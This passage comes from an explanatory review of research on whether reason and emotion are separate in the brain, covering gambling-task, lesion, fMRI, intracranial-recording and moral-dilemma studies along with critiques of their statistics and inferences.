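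It is also uncertain what the sweating means. In a study that Dunn and colleagues discuss, Tomb and others changed the decks so that the profitable ones had the larger wins and penalties. Players still chose the good decks more often, but now they sweated more before choosing from them, so the response seems to follow the size of the stakes. Damasio and his colleagues answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative, which the theory allows. But then sweating before choosing from a bad deck could be a warning or an attraction, and the 1996 result does not show which.

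In 2019 Simonovic and colleagues combined the studies that had recorded skin conductance in healthy players. Wright and Rakow note that the search found 3,999 articles that mentioned the game, but only 20 studies that measured the anticipatory response. Across 15 of these, players with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.22. Differences in sweating therefore accounted for about 5 percent (0.22 squared) of the differences in performance.

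The theory depends more on a second result, the difference between responses before bad decks and before good ones, because a signal that is equally strong for every deck cannot help a player avoid the bad ones. Only eight studies examined this difference, and the effect size was 0.10, which explains about 1 percent of the variation. The results varied between studies and showed signs of publication bias, in which studies that find no effect go unpublished, so the true effect may be even smaller.

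A correlation between people can also hide what happens within each person. People who sweat more throughout the game may do better because they are paying more attention, without being warned about particular decks. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, separated differences between players from changes within each player by reanalysing 4,900 choices made by 49 players in an earlier experiment. For each choice, they compared the player's sweat response with that player's own average. When the response was one standard deviation higher than usual, the odds of picking from a risky deck were 14 percent higher. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either kind of deck would pick a risky one about 53 percent of the time.

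The effect appeared only in about the first 30 cards, and the evidence that it changed during the game fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Players' average levels of response made no detectable difference. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the early responses are warnings that players do not yet heed, and that the same signals may later steer them towards the safe decks. The estimated effect falls over time, but only to roughly zero by the last card. The responses could equally reflect excitement about a $100 win, or a decision the player has already made to take a risk.

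Wright and Rakow used simpler games in which players chose between two machines and the better machine changed without warning. In two experiments with 36 players each, players learned which machine was better and adapted when it changed, but their skin responses before choosing did not reliably predict good choices. Overall, the evidence from healthy players gives little support to the idea that bodily signals guide them through such games. It does not rule out the "as-if" loop, which skin conductance cannot detect.

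### Injuries that improved decisions

Damasio's book also describes a patient with vmPFC damage who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers panicked and braked when they began to skid, but he remembered that braking was wrong and drove on calmly. When Damasio then offered him two dates for his next appointment, he spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until someone told him which to take. The absence of fear helped him on the ice, but a mild preference or some impatience would have helped him choose a date.

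Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, looked for a situation in which such patients would do better than healthy people. Each player received $20 of play money, which they would exchange for a gift certificate at the end. In each of 20 rounds they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. If they lost the toss they lost the dollar, and if they won they received $2.50. The expected value of a bet is the average of the two results:

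½ × $0 + ½ × $2.50 = $1.25

Because each $1 bet returns more than $1 on average, someone who wants the most money on average should bet every time and would expect to finish with $25 instead of $20. The risk is small, because eight wins in 20 tosses are enough to get the $20 back, and the chance of winning fewer is only about 13 percent.

The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage to areas important for emotion (the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex, or the areas that represent the state of the body) with 19 healthy people and seven patients who had damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex.

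| Group | Rounds in which they bet | After losing a bet | After winning a bet | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy people | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Patients with lateral prefrontal damage | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

All three groups began by betting often. The healthy people grew more cautious as the game went on, especially after a loss, even though the result of one coin toss does not affect the next. The patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet as often after losing as after winning.

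The final sums exaggerate the patients' advantage, since part of it was luck. Each bet gains 25 cents on average, so betting in 83.7 percent of the rounds should leave a player with about $24.20. The patients with lateral prefrontal damage were unlucky, and should have ended with about $23. The number of bets is a fairer measure, and it differs greatly between the groups.

The reason the patients bet more is less certain. Shiv and colleagues attribute it to weaker emotional reactions to losses, but they did not measure what anyone felt during the game. All 15 patients had earlier done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, so they may have taken risks in both games without judging either well, and come out ahead only where taking risks was profitable. In that case, something in healthy people would still be discouraging them from betting after a loss, but the patients' higher winnings would not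 show that they had reasoned better. Their lack of caution helped them in 20 rounds with known odds and small stakes, but it would be dangerous with a stake as large as a house.

Bechara speculated after the study that successful stock market investors might be "functional psychopaths", who control their emotions unusually well or feel them less strongly. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), which reported the remark, also quoted Shiv's reminder that people with such brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends. Volz and Hertwig (2016) write that whether an emotion's influence is reasonable depends on how well it fits the environment. Evidence from one game therefore cannot settle whether reason or emotion should rule.

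### Losses without an amygdala

Most people are loss averse, meaning a loss affects their choices more than a gain of the same size. They will turn down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $150, though the gamble is worth $25 on average. De Martino and colleagues (2010) offered gambles with possible gains and losses to two patients in whom disease had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. According to *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion*, the patients showed no loss aversion but responded normally to the size of a reward. They therefore still cared about money, but did not give losses the extra weight that other people do.

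This result fits the betting study, where three of the 15 patients had amygdala damage, and makes it unlikely that general confusion about money explains the patients' choices. But some biases in risky choice may not depend on the amygdala. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (2010), Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues tested two patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare inherited condition that can destroy the amygdala. The researchers described the same options to them either as possible gains or as possible losses. Most people choose differently depending on the description, and earlier brain-scan studies had linked this framing effect to amygdala activity. The two patients showed the effect as strongly as expected for healthy people, although they gambled more overall.

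Being less cautious did not always help, either. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* describes a computer game in which players collected tokens while a predator might wake up and chase them. Two patients with amygdala damage from birth spent less time in the safe corner and collected more tokens than healthy players, but they did not have more tokens at the end.

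### What a handful of patients can show

If even two patients without a working amygdala show the framing effect, then the effect does not require an amygdala, no matter how many healthy people's scans link the two. But Urbach-Wiethe disease begins early in life, so the patients' brains may have developed another way to produce the effect. Talmi and colleagues raise this kind of doubt themselves.

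The absence of an ability is harder to interpret. Some healthy people are not loss averse, so De Martino's two patients might not have been even without amygdala damage. Chance is unlikely to explain both cases, but two people are too few to show how much loss aversion the average person would lose if their amygdala were destroyed. No one tested these patients, or most of the Iowa patients, before they fell ill. Elliot's history partly makes up for this, since his family and employers could see how much he had changed.

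There are also fewer patients than the number of studies suggests. The patients in the betting study came from a registry at the University of Iowa, and earlier papers on the card game had already described them. When the same few people do badly on one task and well on another, the results show that both patterns occur in those people, but the second task does not add an independent sample. These patients often had damage elsewhere too. Two of the three with amygdala damage in the betting study had had a brain infection that also left them with severe memory loss, though Shiv and colleagues found that excluding these two did not affect the results.

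Elliot lost most of his feeling but kept his scores on reasoning tests. This supports the kinds claim, because it is hard to explain if feeling and reasoning are a single process. But the separation was incomplete. He also lost the ability to use his reasoning to run his life, and the same injury may have caused both losses independently. Patients with vmPFC damage also differ from healthy people in their moral judgements and their responses to unfair offers, and here too the injury may have affected feeling and judgement independently.

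The patients give much less support to the brain claim, that reason and emotion run on separate systems. If they did, damage to an emotional region should leave decisions as good as before or better, and damage to a region for deliberate control should leave feelings in control of people's choices. Damage to the vmPFC impaired both feeling and choosing. Bechara and colleagues agree with their critics that damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex can also impair performance on the card game, which they attribute to poor working memory. The betting study is less clear. After a loss, the seven patients with lateral prefrontal damage bet about as rarely as healthy people did, but their betting differed more between wins and losses than healthy people's did. That fits the idea that they had less control over their reactions, though with seven patients the difference may be chance.

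## Evidence from brain imaging and electrical recording

Few people have injuries like Elliot's, so researchers have also looked for separate systems for reason and emotion in the brains of healthy volunteers, mostly with fMRI. Two influential studies from the 2000s seemed to find them. One looked at people deciding whether to wait for money, and the other at people whose choices depended on how the options were worded. Later studies of the same kinds of choice pointed to other explanations.

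### Waiting for a larger reward

Many people would take $20 today over $22 in two weeks, yet would take $22 in 28 weeks over $20 in 26 weeks. The extra wait is two weeks in both cases, so immediacy seems to have an appeal of its own. Economists often describe this with two numbers. One, δ, is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each week of delay. The other, β, is a further reduction for anything that is not available now:

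value now = amount

value after t weeks = β × δᵗ × amount

With β = 0.8 and a weekly δ of 0.99, $22 in two weeks is worth about $17 now, which is less than $20 today. If the choice is instead between $20 in 26 weeks and $22 in 28 weeks, β reduces both sums equally, and the $22 is worth more, at about $13.30 against $12.30.

McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, asked whether the pull of immediate rewards comes from its own brain system. They scanned 14 volunteers choosing between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Volunteers had to wait longer, between two and six weeks, to get a larger amount. Parts of the limbic system, a loose name for structures that researchers have long linked to emotion and reward, were more active when one of the options was available immediately.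 The lateral prefrontal cortex and part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, were active in all the choices. These two areas were more active relative to the limbic areas when people chose the later reward.

The limbic areas may have been responding to how much the options were worth, regardless of when they were due. People usually value money now more than money later, so a pair of options that includes an immediate reward tends to be worth more to them. That could explain why the results look like an impatient emotional system competing with a patient reasoning one.

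Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, designed a study that could tell these explanations apart. Ten people chose repeatedly between $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of between a few hours and six months. The immediate offer never changed, so any difference in activity from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed offer. From each person's choices, Kable and Glimcher estimated how quickly money lost value for that person:

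subjective value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay in days)

The number k is larger for impatient people. An offer of $40 in 30 days is worth about $31 to someone with a k of 0.01, who should wait for it, but only $16 to someone with a k of 0.05, who should take the $20.

Activity in the ventral striatum (a reward area deep in the brain), the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value that each person placed on the delayed money. These are largely the areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to immediate rewards. An impatient system should have responded much less to delayed money than the person's own choices implied, but these areas did not.

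Ten people is a small sample, but the result is hard to explain if those areas respond only to immediate rewards. It does not show whether the lateral prefrontal cortex has a special role in patience. Figner and colleagues (2010) tested this by briefly disrupting the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of how attractive each reward was did not change. This suggests that one set of areas registers what an option is worth, and that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people act on that value when a smaller reward is available immediately. This is a division of labour, but not one between emotion and reason, because the same areas register the appeal of money today and the worth of money in six months, which people can only judge by thinking ahead.

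### The same choice in different words

Benedetto De Martino and colleagues (2006) told 20 students and graduates in London that they had received a sum such as £50, and that they could either keep part of it for certain or gamble on keeping or losing it all. In half of the choices the sure option was worded as "keep £20", and in the other half as "lose £30", which leaves the same £20. People gambled in 43 percent of the choices when the sure option was worded as a gain and 62 percent when it was worded as a loss, a difference known as the framing effect.

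De Martino and colleagues found that the amygdala was more active when people's choices followed the wording of the options, that is, when they took a sure gain or gambled to avoid a sure loss. When people chose against the wording, the anterior cingulate cortex was more active. Many researchers link this strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobes to effort and to detecting conflict. The team concluded that an emotional system drives the framing effect and that the cingulate activity reflected a conflict between that system and a more analytic one.

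To get from "the amygdala was active" to "emotion drove the choice", one has to make a reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process took place because a brain region was active. How good such an inference is depends on how often the region is active when the process is absent. Russell Poldrack (2006) worked this out for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. In a database of imaging results, it was active in about 19 percent of comparisons that involved language and 8 percent of those that did not. If we think beforehand that a task is as likely as not to involve language, and then see activity in Broca's area, the probability becomes

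(0.19 × 0.5) ÷ (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5) ≈ 0.7

In Poldrack's calculation, activity in Broca's area raises the probability that a task involved language from 50 to about 70 percent, which is some evidence but far from proof. The result depends on the starting estimate. If only one task in ten involved language, the same activity would raise the probability to only about 21 percent.

The amygdala responds to rewards, surprises and ambiguous sights as well as to threats, so its activity alone can't show that people were afraid of losing money. The other half of De Martino's interpretation, that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex showed reasoning holding emotion back, has the same weakness. *Neural evidence for description dependent reward processing in the framing effect* suggests that this region also helps to evaluate how much an outcome matters.

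Surprisingly, the strength of the amygdala response in De Martino's data did not predict who was most affected by the wording. The people who were least affected had more activity related to the framing effect in the orbitofrontal cortex and the vmPFC, which are usually classed as emotional regions. De Martino and colleagues suggested that these people represent their own emotional biases more accurately and so can correct for them. If this explanation is right, emotional information makes people more consistent.

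### Emotion or lack of effort?

People may follow the wording because it is easiest, without any strong feeling. Li, Smith and colleagues (2017) compared this explanation with the emotional one in *Reason's Enemy Is Not Emotion*. They gave a version of the same task to 143 people, seven times as many as De Martino had. Each person made 126 choices, half of them for a charity. They gambled 55 percent of the time when the sure option was worded as a loss and 37 percent when it was worded as a gain. The effect was much the same whether the money was for themselves or for charity.

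Li and colleagues also found more amygdala activity when people followed the wording. But many other regions were more active too, including several in the default mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people rest or let their minds wander. The researchers compared the whole pattern, rather than a single region, with 2,592 maps from Neurosynth, a database that drew on more than 8,000 published imaging studies. Each map shows where activity is most closely associated with a term such as "fear" or "working memory". This is still reverse inference, but it is based on counts of what studies have reported rather than on what one region is known for.

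The pattern for following the wording most resembled the maps for terms such as "resting" and "default". The pattern for choosing against it most resembled the maps for "task", "working" and "executive". Correlations with the emotion maps were weak, at 0.14 for "fear", 0.17 for "anger" and 0.07 for "anxiety", where 1 would be a perfect match. Li and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow the wording on a given choice when their brain activity more closely resembled the resting maps, even after allowing for how long the choice took. Resemblance to the emotion maps did not detectably predict choices.

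One part of this comparison favored the researchers' conclusion. They chose the ten resting-type maps because these were the best matches, out of all 2,592, for the activity they were trying to explain, but they chose the six emotion maps by topic. They then tested both sets on the same people's choices, where the best-matching maps were likely to do better. The ranking itself is more convincing, because the emotion maps had the same chance as any others to rank highest.

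Li and colleagues did not measure what anyone felt. They also excluded 61 people who made too few choices of any one type, so the results may not apply to people who always gamble or always follow the wording. The default mode network is also active when people think about others, so its activity may not reflect low engagement. The researchers consider this alternative, and the similar results when people chose for themselves and for a charity count somewhat against it.

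Even with these reservations, the emotional explanation of framing is now the weaker one, especially because Talmi's two patients showed the effect without a working amygdala. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes another imaging study in which an area in the right frontal lobe responded to the wording and the amygdala had no direct role. The review concludes that neuroscience has not settled which process causes the effect. People may also have feelings about the wording that don't cause their choices.

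If Li and colleagues are right, framing involves a difference in mental effort. This would fit a dual-process theory that leaves emotion out of the definition of fast thinking, and a bias would not show that emotion had overridden reason.

### Maps compiled from many studies

Many imaging studies have small samples, a weakness researchers can partly overcome by combining the brain locations reported across studies. Kristen Lindquist and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, combined the locations from 91 studies in which people experienced or perceived fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. They found little sign that any region was consistently active for one of these emotions and only that one. The amygdala, for example, was often active in studies of fear but also in studies of other emotions.

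Vytal and Hamann (2010) had combined 83 studies and reported that each of the same five emotions had a characteristic pattern of activity. The two conclusions are less contradictory than they sound, because Vytal and Hamann mainly asked whether the patterns for two emotions could be told apart. A region that is active more often in fear than in sadness helps to distinguish them, even if it is also active in many other states. Lindquist's test was stricter, and it is the appropriate one for deciding whether the amygdala is a fear centre.

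The dispute over whether each emotion has its own brain region matters less to the division between reason and emotion than people often assume. Fear and anger could use all the same regions and share none with reasoning, or each could have its own region that also takes part in reasoning. The useful comparison for testing whether the brain separates reason from emotion is between emotional and non-emotional tasks.

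*Towards a human self-regulation system* (Langner, Leiberg and colleagues, 2018) compared how people control their emotions with how they control their actions. Earlier studies had suggested that one network does both, as we might expect if a single faculty of reason restrained every kind of impulse. Langner and colleagues combined the results of many studies in two large meta-analyses and found that the two kinds of control rely on mostly different networks. The networks overlapped in four regions, in the parietal cortex, the middle of the frontal lobes and the insula, a fold of cortex that helps to register the state of the body. The researchers regard these regions as the core of a general system for self-control.

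There may be a common core, but much of self-control depends on what a person is trying to control. Part of the difference may also come from the experiments. In a typical study of emotion control, people reinterpret an upsetting picture, which uses language and memory. In a typical study of action control, they stop themselves from pressing a button, which uses little of either. Either way, people do not simply use the same "rational" part of the brain to suppress anger and to suppress a habit. The insula's place in the core also fits poorly with the idea of a "rational" part of the brain, since researchers more often link the insula to bodily feeling than to reason.

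### One system or two?

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa thinks we should expect these findings, and that it is a mistake to look for emotion and cognition in separate places in the brain. In *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain* (2013), he argues that mental functions arise from networks that span much of the brain. A single region belongs to several networks, and what it contributes depends on which other regions are active with it. On this view, calling the amygdala emotional describes only part of what it does.

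*The neurobiology of emotion–cognition interactions*, which Pessoa co-wrote, gives examples of how closely the supposed two systems work together. When people are hungry, deep regions including the amygdala help direct their attention to food by strengthening activity in frontal, parietal and sensory areas. The upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, a standard "cognitive" region, appears to protect working memory from emotional distraction. Some effects last far longer than a passing feeling. In one experiment, the connection between the amygdala and the nearby hippocampus was still altered more than two hours after intense social stress. Anxiety makes people more alert to possible threats but disrupts their working memory.

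These examples are strong evidence against two systems that work separately and interact only when they disagree. But the paper also reports that brief emotional pictures make it harder for people to stop an action they have started, and that when emotional distraction impairs working memory, activity rises in regions such as the amygdala and falls in the frontal and parietal regions that keep information in mind. A defender of the conflict claim could cite these findings as cases of emotion getting in the way of thought. They are one kind of case among several, so they support the view that conflict sometimes happens, not that it is typical.

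Lisa Feldman Barrett goes further than Pessoa on emotion. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* (Dreisbach, 2022) gives a sympathetic account of her theory. According to the theory, people are always in some state of core affect, a mixture of how pleasant and how agitated they feel, but like body temperature, it mostly goes unnoticed. An emotion such as fear arises when the brain uses past experience and culture to make sense of this state and the situation. Fear is therefore a category with very varied members, like "things to take on a picnic". Someone's fear before an exam may have little in common, in the body or the brain, with the same person's fear of a dog, so we should not expect all cases of fear to share a "fingerprint" in the brain.

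Barrett applies the same idea to the line between thinking and feeling. At any moment people have information from their senses, from inside the body and from memory. They experience a thought, an emotion or a memory depending on which of these is in the foreground. The difference in experience is real, but on this view it does not correspond to two kinds of brain process.

Dreisbach supports the link with experiments on how thinking affects mood, the reverse of the usual order. People's moods improved after a task that asked for many different ideas and worsened after a task that asked for one correct answer. Dreisbach concludes that how we feel and how we think are two sides of the same thing. But the results would also fit if feeling and thinking were separate things that affect each other, just as exercise makes people hungry although exercise and hunger are different. Dreisbach acknowledges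 another difficulty. If a good mood simply is a flexible way of thinking, then people in a good mood who don't think more flexibly can't count against the theory, because its defenders can always say that those people weren't in a good mood.

Brain imaging has not found a distinct signature for each emotion. Those who think that some circuits are specialised for emotion can reasonably reply that fMRI is too coarse to separate neighbouring groups of cells that do different jobs. Researchers can target cells more precisely in animals. Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues (2011) used light to activate a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, in male mice. The mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. A scan at the resolution used in people would probably miss such a circuit. Defenders of the distinction also point to recalcitrant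 fears, which are easier to explain if some of the mechanisms of fear do not depend on what people know.

Barrett answers that attacking is a behaviour, not an emotion, since people are often angry without hitting anyone and soldiers may attack without anger. Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the research on the amygdala and threat, has come to a similar view and now prefers to speak of survival circuits instead of fear circuits. But if a readiness to act is usually part of an emotion, a circuit that produces a readiness to attack is specialised for one part of anger. The evidence then supports a middle position: some circuits are specialised for parts of emotions, but a whole episode of anger also uses networks that people need for thinking. This position contradicts most of the brain claim, which also requires a reasoning system that works without the emotional one.

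### "Go" and "avoid" in the orbitofrontal cortex

Electrodes inside the skull can pick up differences that scans miss. *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value* (Ma, 2026) reports recordings from people making risky choices. The lateral prefrontal cortex, which the simplified map links to deliberate control, carried the more lasting signal of how much an option was worth to the person. The front of the insula and part of the temporal lobe responded more strongly to how difficult the choice was. Within each region, mostly different recording sites carried the two signals. The recordings therefore show specialisation, but between value and difficulty rather than between emotion and reason.

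In September 2026 Clara Starkweather, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues published recordings in *Nature Neuroscience* that come closer to recording a conflict as it happens. The six patients already had electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex because of epilepsy or psychiatric illness. They played a video game in which they walked through a maze collecting rubies from treasure chests. Each hallway held some number of chests and lit bombs, and players lost a point for each bomb that exploded. They could see what a hallway held before deciding whether to go down it or skip it. According to Nautilus' *How Your Brain See-Saws between Risk and Reward* (2026), they heard eerie music and heavy breathing as they approached the bombs.

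*面对选择，大脑是如何拍板的* (2026), an article on the Beijing news site 千龙网, describes two brain sites about two centimetres apart. Activity at the inner site rose before a player took a risk, and activity at the outer one rose before a player avoided it. When one went up, the other went down. If a hallway had plenty of treasure and no bombs, the "go" signal quickly became the stronger one. If treasure and bombs were evenly matched, the two signals alternated several times before the player decided. The researchers could use this activity to predict the choice half a second before the player made it, with better than chance accuracy.

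Many models of decision-making assume that evidence builds up steadily until it reaches a threshold. In these recordings, the signals alternated instead. This is good evidence that a hard choice can involve competing signals in the brain, which a person may experience as being torn. The alternation also loosely resembles Chrysippus's idea that people who feel torn are switching rapidly between judgements, though the recordings can't show whether the signals were judgements.

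The researchers identified the "go" and "avoid" signals by the choice that followed, not by how the player reached it, so the results don't support matching either signal to reason or emotion. A player might enter a hallway out of greed or because a quick count suggests that the rubies outweigh the bombs, and might skip it out of fear or because the count comes out badly. Both signals also come from sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, which contributes to emotion and to judging how much options are worth. To test for a clash between reason and emotion, an experimenter would have to change one while leaving the other alone, for example by making the music more frightening without changing the payoffs, and then see which signal changed.

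UCSF's announcement, *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* (2026), describes the two sites as arguing until one overrules the other. This suggests that the sites have different points of view, but the data would fit equally well if activity at one site simply fell whenever activity at the other rose. Nautilus describes the area as the place where the brain calculates such decisions, but recordings cannot establish that either, since the signals may reflect a decision that is forming elsewhere.

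Other recordings suggest that more of the brain is involved. In *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans*, Staveland, Oberschulte and Berger (2026) recorded brain activity in 20 epilepsy patients playing a game like Pac-Man, in which they collected rewards while risking an attack. As the players moved towards larger rewards and greater danger, a slow rhythm grew stronger in the hippocampus, the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The rhythm weakened rapidly when the players turned to escape. De Martino and colleagues had described the amygdala and the anterior cingulate as competing, but here both showed the same change at the same time.

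Stimulation gives better evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex influences choices. *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity* (Skular, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that stimulating this area made people more averse to risk, and that slow rhythms there reflected lasting differences between people's preferences. The Chinese article also mentions a related trial in which stimulating nerve fibres connected to avoidance helped people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder make more balanced decisions. Someone with this disorder may know that the door is locked and still feel compelled to check it, so such a treatment may change what people do without giving them new reasons.

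Among recent results, one from Thomas Elston's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin sounds most like the traditional contest between reason and emotion. In Grisham (2026), *The Brain's Tug-of-War Between Impulse and Self-Control*, Elston says that the researchers directly observed how the brain detects a need for self-control and interrupts automatic behaviour. This is a conflict between two ways of controlling action, and either may involve emotion. A man who flicks the light switch during a power cut is acting automatically and feels little emotion. If he puts down a second doughnut partly because he dreads his next blood test, he is using self-control with the help of an emotion.

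## Moral dilemmas and unfair offers

In the gambling and investment studies, the better choice was usually the one that earned more money. Moral choices have no such agreed standard, so it would be useful to know whether a moral answer comes from reasoning or from a gut reaction. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene, then at Princeton, reported brain-scan evidence that some moral answers come from reasoning and others from gut reactions. He and the philosopher Peter Singer later argued that this evidence gives us grounds to trust some moral judgements less than others.

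### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can hit a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think you should. In a second case, you stand on a footbridge next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people think you should not, although in both cases acting would kill one person and save five.

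Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies both answers. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track is only in the way. But suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley then uses that person too, yet most people still approve of turning it.

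In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) studied why people answer as they do, not whether they are right. They proposed that people answer the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses more emotion than that of hitting a switch. They expected brain areas linked to emotion to be more active in cases like the footbridge, and the few people who approve of pushing to answer slowly because they are going against their feelings.

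The researchers wrote 60 dilemmas, some of which were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. They classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and do more than redirect an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included pushing the stranger and taking one person's organs to save five others. The impersonal ones included hitting the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

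In each of two experiments, nine people answered the dilemmas in a scanner. The personal dilemmas produced more activity than the impersonal ones in the medial frontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the angular gyrus, all of which earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in parietal areas linked to working memory. People who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than people who rejected it, but there was no such difference for the impersonal dilemmas. The researchers called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning it described how people judge, not how they should.

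The scans are weak evidence of emotion. The three areas are also part of the default mode network, which is active when people think about others, so the personal dilemmas may simply have made the volunteers think more about the people involved. The two sets of dilemmas also differed in many ways besides how emotional they were.

Greene later developed a dual-process theory of moral judgement, in which automatic emotional responses drive judgements typical of deontological ethics, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result overall. Controlled reasoning drives judgements typical of utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. The two processes compete, so the theory is a version of the conflict claim. The match between each process and a school of moral philosophy is loose, because the labels apply to answers and not to the people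 who give them. The philosopher Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that nearly all deontologists would turn the trolley, yet Greene counts this as the utilitarian answer.

### The reaction times

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, went through the 2001 reaction times dilemma by dilemma. They found that the difference between approving and rejecting came from a few items that were hardly dilemmas, in which someone would do terrible harm for no good reason. Almost everyone rejected these at once. If hard dilemmas take eight seconds whichever answer people give, and easy ones take four seconds and everybody says no, the average "no" will be faster than the average "yes", even though approving takes no longer than rejecting in any one dilemma. When they looked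 only at cases where there was some reason for the harm, the difference disappeared.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the reanalysis but argued that later studies gave the theory better support. In one, doing a second mental task while judging dilemmas slowed people's approvals of harm but not their rejections. In another, the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people gave the utilitarian answer to a difficult personal dilemma. People with more working memory also gave that answer more often.

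These results suggest that approving of the harm takes mental effort, at least for many people. They do not show that the refusal is emotional, since a fast and effortless answer can also come from a habit or a learned rule. However, Greene reports that volunteers who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than other answers when they had no second task to do, so the utilitarian answer may come easily to these people. Experiments that record people's first answers before they reflect can test more directly whether approval takes effort.

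### Patients who approve of the harm

Patients with vmPFC damage, who also do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, provide a better test of whether feeling causes the refusal. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared how six such patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people judged 50 scenarios. The six patients had normal intelligence, but their skin hardly responded to disturbing pictures, and their families described a severe loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

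The patients judged the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as everyone else did. They also agreed with everyone else on eight of the 21 personal scenarios. For example, they all said no to abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The other 13 set a personal harm against a larger benefit, for example, smothering a crying baby to save a group of people. In each of these, a larger share of the patients than of the other participants approved of the harm. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients.

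Greene later described this as about five times as many utilitarian judgements, but 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not of the number of judgements. If half the healthy people approved of an action, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 82 percent of the patients did. That is still a large difference, although with six patients the comparison with the healthy group only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

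Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients knew the ordinary moral rules, such as those against harming people and for saving lives, but lacked the feeling that normally settles a conflict between them. This explains why the patients rejected pointless cruelty, where the rules don't conflict. Caltech's *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows* said more simply that the patients could quickly "do the arithmetic".

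Later studies have confirmed that such patients more often approve of sacrificing one person. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of studies of vmPFC damage, describes one study in which they did so even when the harm was impersonal, and another in which their skin did not respond before they approved of a harm. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They approved of the sacrifice less often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed more arousal.

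Together these studies are good evidence that feeling contributes to the refusal. They do not show that people who approve of the harm reason better, because a person can approve either after thinking carefully about the five lives or because she cares little about the one. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, tied utilitarian answers to reduced activity in a region of the frontal lobes, which they interpreted as a weaker aversion to harming. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* likewise links these answers to lower concern for the victim.

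Other experiments also make it unlikely that the patients were moved by concern for the greater good. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, participants offered money to a man who had lost his son. All 16 people in the comparison groups offered him more than they offered someone in a neutral condition. Only two of the eight vmPFC patients clearly did, and four offered him less. According to the 2023 review, these patients also judge other people's actions mainly by the outcome and give less weight to the intention, a standard by which someone who tries to poison a colleague and fails has done little wrong.

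### Unfair offers

If the patients approved of pushing because they had less emotion and so reasoned more freely, they should also be better than healthy people at ignoring an insult when money is at stake. Researchers can test this with the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. But people reject offers of about 20 percent roughly half the time, and they often say that the offer made them angry.

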